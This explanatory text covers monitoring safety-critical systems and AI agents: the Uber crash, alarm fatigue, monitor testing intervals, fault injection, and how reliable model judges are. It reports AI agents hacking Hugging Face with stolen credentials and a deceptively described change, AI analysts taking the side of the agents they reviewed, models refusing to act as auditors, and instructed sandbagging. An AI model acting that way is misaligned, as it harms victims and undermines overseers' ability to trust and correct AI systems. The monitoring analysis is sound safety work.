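### Safeguards that were off

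On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with factory-installed systems to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, those systems were designed to deactivate while Uber's self-driving system was being tested.

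Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It didn't brake hard because its design ruled out emergency braking when that could only reduce the severity of a crash. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph.

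This left the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash.

Uber did not enable emergency braking under computer control because it wanted to reduce the potential for erratic driving, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can also cause an accident. But Uber dealt with false alarms by removing the automatic response altogether and relying on a person who would have had about a second to react.

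Cost is another reason to leave a monitor off or run it on only some actions. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect policy violations in its models' outputs. These originally added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

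### When people stop responding to alarms

Someone who has investigated fifty alarms and found one real problem has good reason to check the next alarm less carefully. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare, as the figures for Claude Code's judge showed.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that computer-security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also report that 71% of analysts experience burnout, but false alarms are probably not the only cause, and the figure doesn't measure what analysts overlook. Anthropic measured misses directly in a study of paid testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

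One fault can also set off many alarms at once. The pilots of Flight 72 received constantly changing messages, including stall and overspeed warnings, and most were false. They had to work out which to believe while recovering from the first dive.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more violations. It may be better to make the response milder, so that a doubtful reading slows a delivery robot down and only a clear one stops it. A builder can also group alarms with the same cause, or require a second, different check to confirm an alarm before it reaches a person. The second check must not depend on the part that may have failed, as the low-fuel warning on the Airbus A340 did.

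### When people rely on the monitor too much

A monitor that seldom needs help gives people a reason to stop paying attention. Uber's operator was on the second loop of an established test route, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without a crash. The NTSB put much of the blame on Uber, which had given operators a tablet that simplified the job and had removed the second operator from each car. Managers could have used the cars' cameras to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

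Designers can become careless in the same way. The safety argument for Simplex doesn't depend on the main system, so a team under pressure might release a planner that it would otherwise have tested for another month. If a monitor catches 90% of the planner's dangerous errors, but the team tolerates ten times as many because the monitor is there, as many errors get through as before the monitor existed. Teams can guard against this by counting the monitor's justified interventions and treating each as a fault in the planner that somebody has to fix.

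### How long a dead monitor can go unnoticed

A delivery robot's monitor can fail silently, with no visible effect until a fault occurs that it should have caught. Someone has to test the monitor to find the failure before then. A planner failure is easier to notice because the robot soon behaves oddly.

Suppose a monitor fails at a rate of λ per hour, and an engineer tests it every *T* hours and repairs it at once if it has failed. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λ*T*. The failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average the monitor has been dead for *T*/2 hours when the engineer finds out. The share of time for which it is unavailable is therefore

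λ*T* × (*T*/2) / *T* = λ*T*/2

This holds as long as λ*T* is small. If the monitor fails once in 100,000 hours on average, λ is 0.00001.

| Time between tests | Share of time without protection |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.05% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.5% |
| 8,760 hours (one year) | 4.4% |

If the planner makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, independently of the monitor's failures, a monitor tested every 1,000 hours will be out of service for one such error every 200,000 hours. Testing it every 100 hours increases that interval to two million hours.

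Testing more often doesn't always help. If the robot keeps driving while the monitor is out of action for a test lasting τ hours, testing adds τ/*T* to the fraction of time the robot is unprotected. The total, λ*T*/2 + τ/*T*, is smallest when *T* = √(2τ/λ), which is about 141 hours for a six-minute test. Testing the monitor while the robot is charging is better still, because it adds no unprotected time.

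The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose it finds 90% of them, and the other 10% stay hidden until the robot retires after 20,000 hours. With a test every 100 hours, the faults that the test can find leave the robot unprotected for 0.045% of the time, and the hidden ones for about 1%. Testing ten times as often would hardly change the total, but a test that finds more of the faults could reduce it much further.

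The unit that misled Flight 72's computers had a hidden fault. It had sent false data on the same aircraft in September 2006, two years before the accident. Maintenance staff tested it by the manufacturer's procedure, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. The unit's built-in tests could detect almost every other problem, but nobody had designed one for this fault. The unit also worked normally again after a restart.

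### Heartbeats and injected faults

A *heartbeat* is a message that the monitor sends at short, regular intervals to show it is running. If the messages stop, the receiver brings the machine to a safe state. When a monitor crashes, this shortens *T* from hours to about a second. Heartbeats have the same weakness as the watchdog timer in the Toyota case, though, because they can continue while the monitor gives the wrong verdicts. A better heartbeat includes a small problem with a known answer, such as an invented obstacle at 30 cm, which the monitor has to process with the same code it uses for real obstacles.

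In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately create a fault and check that the monitor detects it and that the machine responds. They might cover a robot's scanner, freeze its data or make the planner send a command to drive into a wall. The test should check that the wheels stop, because a monitor can detect the fault and still fail to stop the robot if its signal doesn't reach the motors.

Engineers who use fault injection need to run the same test without the fault and confirm that the fault took effect. Gurram's test, which injected faults by altering tool calls, shows why both checks are needed. The monitor stopped about 12 of the 374 tasks with an altered call, and these would have looked like detections if the comparison run had not shown that it stopped about 13 of the same tasks when nothing was wrong. The model Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to withstand the altered calls almost perfectly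 because it made no tool call in 165 of 175 runs, so there was rarely a call to alter.

Fault injection also tests only the faults that somebody has thought of. The A330's computers would have passed any test that injected one spike at a time. Varying the number and timing of faults makes the tests more likely to reveal combinations that cause failures, as does adding every real incident to the set of tests.

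### Testing again after a change

Even an improvement to the main system can make a working monitor useless. The agents in Gurram's study originally had no description of the details each tool required, so they made many malformed calls, which the monitor could count. When Gurram supplied the descriptions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 28% to 55% and most malformed calls disappeared. The monitor's rule about failed calls then applied to only 2.7% of tasks. In a replay of recorded tasks, the monitor as a whole did worse than withholding answers at random.

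A delivery robot needs more distance to stop when it carries heavier parcels, so a monitor that still uses the old stopping distance will switch to the fallback too late.

A model judge also needs retesting when it is changed. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) asked several models to review records of agents' behaviour. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused, although an older one complied. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would have solved this. But a company that upgraded its judge automatically could leave its agents unreviewed unless it treated a refusal as a missing verdict. Small changes in wording matter too. Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt on the same answers, and their agreement with human markers ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

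### Who checks a model judge

Engineers can test a fixed rule on thousands of cases with known answers, but it is much harder to check a model that reports on more material than any person could read.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when it investigated how a large group of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought. Semafor compares the length of the text to 10,000 novels, so the researchers had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing.

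METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how unreliable these analysts were. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents had approved the change. A second opinion from the same model did not protect against a fault that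 both analysts shared, and monitors that check one another have the same problem.

About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no case of an analyst lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

The researchers checked some of the work by hand, but short extracts were hard to interpret without the surrounding text. Spot checks also miss rare errors. If 1% of a thousand pages contain a serious mistake, someone who reads 50 pages at random has a 60% chance of finding none. METR believed that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. The researchers could check some of their methods against facts. For example, they had to reconstruct when each action took place, and they tested the reconstruction against exact times that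 OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

Researchers can check the judge itself in a similar way, by testing it on known violations. Hall and Thompson tested judges on records that METR had collected earlier, in which people had marked the misbehaviour. The best judges caught nearly all the cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities, while wrongly flagging 5% of acceptable records. Most of the cases of hidden abilities were artificial, because researchers had told a model to do badly and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. Natural cases may be harder or easier to catch.

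These rates are too poor for finding every violation but good enough for estimating how common violations are. Suppose a judge catches 80% of violations, wrongly flags 5% of acceptable records, and flags 800 of 10,000 records in total. If *p* is the true share of violations, then

0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.08

which gives *p* = 4%, or 400 violations. The judge has found 320 of these, missed 80 and raised 480 false alarms. A person who needs to deal with each violation has a lot of work left, but a company that wants to know whether violations are becoming more common has a usable answer, provided the judge's error rates are the same on its own records as on the test cases.

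The number of test cases limits how low a miss rate a builder can claim for a judge. A judge that catches all of 100 known violations could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The builder should also withhold some cases from the people who tune the judge, or they may fit it to the test and its score will overstate how well it catches new violations.

The answers to the test cases can be wrong too. In Gurram's study, three people marked 100 of the agents' answers and all agreed on 91. The recalculated results disagreed with their majority verdict in 18 cases. Gurram examined these and found that the recalculation was right in 16, the people were right in none, and two were unclear. The people had compared each answer with a description of the task, which didn't contain the correct values. Three model judges given the same descriptions estimated that the altered calls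 raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, but the true increase was 22 points.

Recalculation works when a tool has a single correct output, as a weather service does. It can't settle whether an agent described a code change deceptively, so a model that judges such questions can be tested only against the judgement of people who have had enough time to read the whole record.
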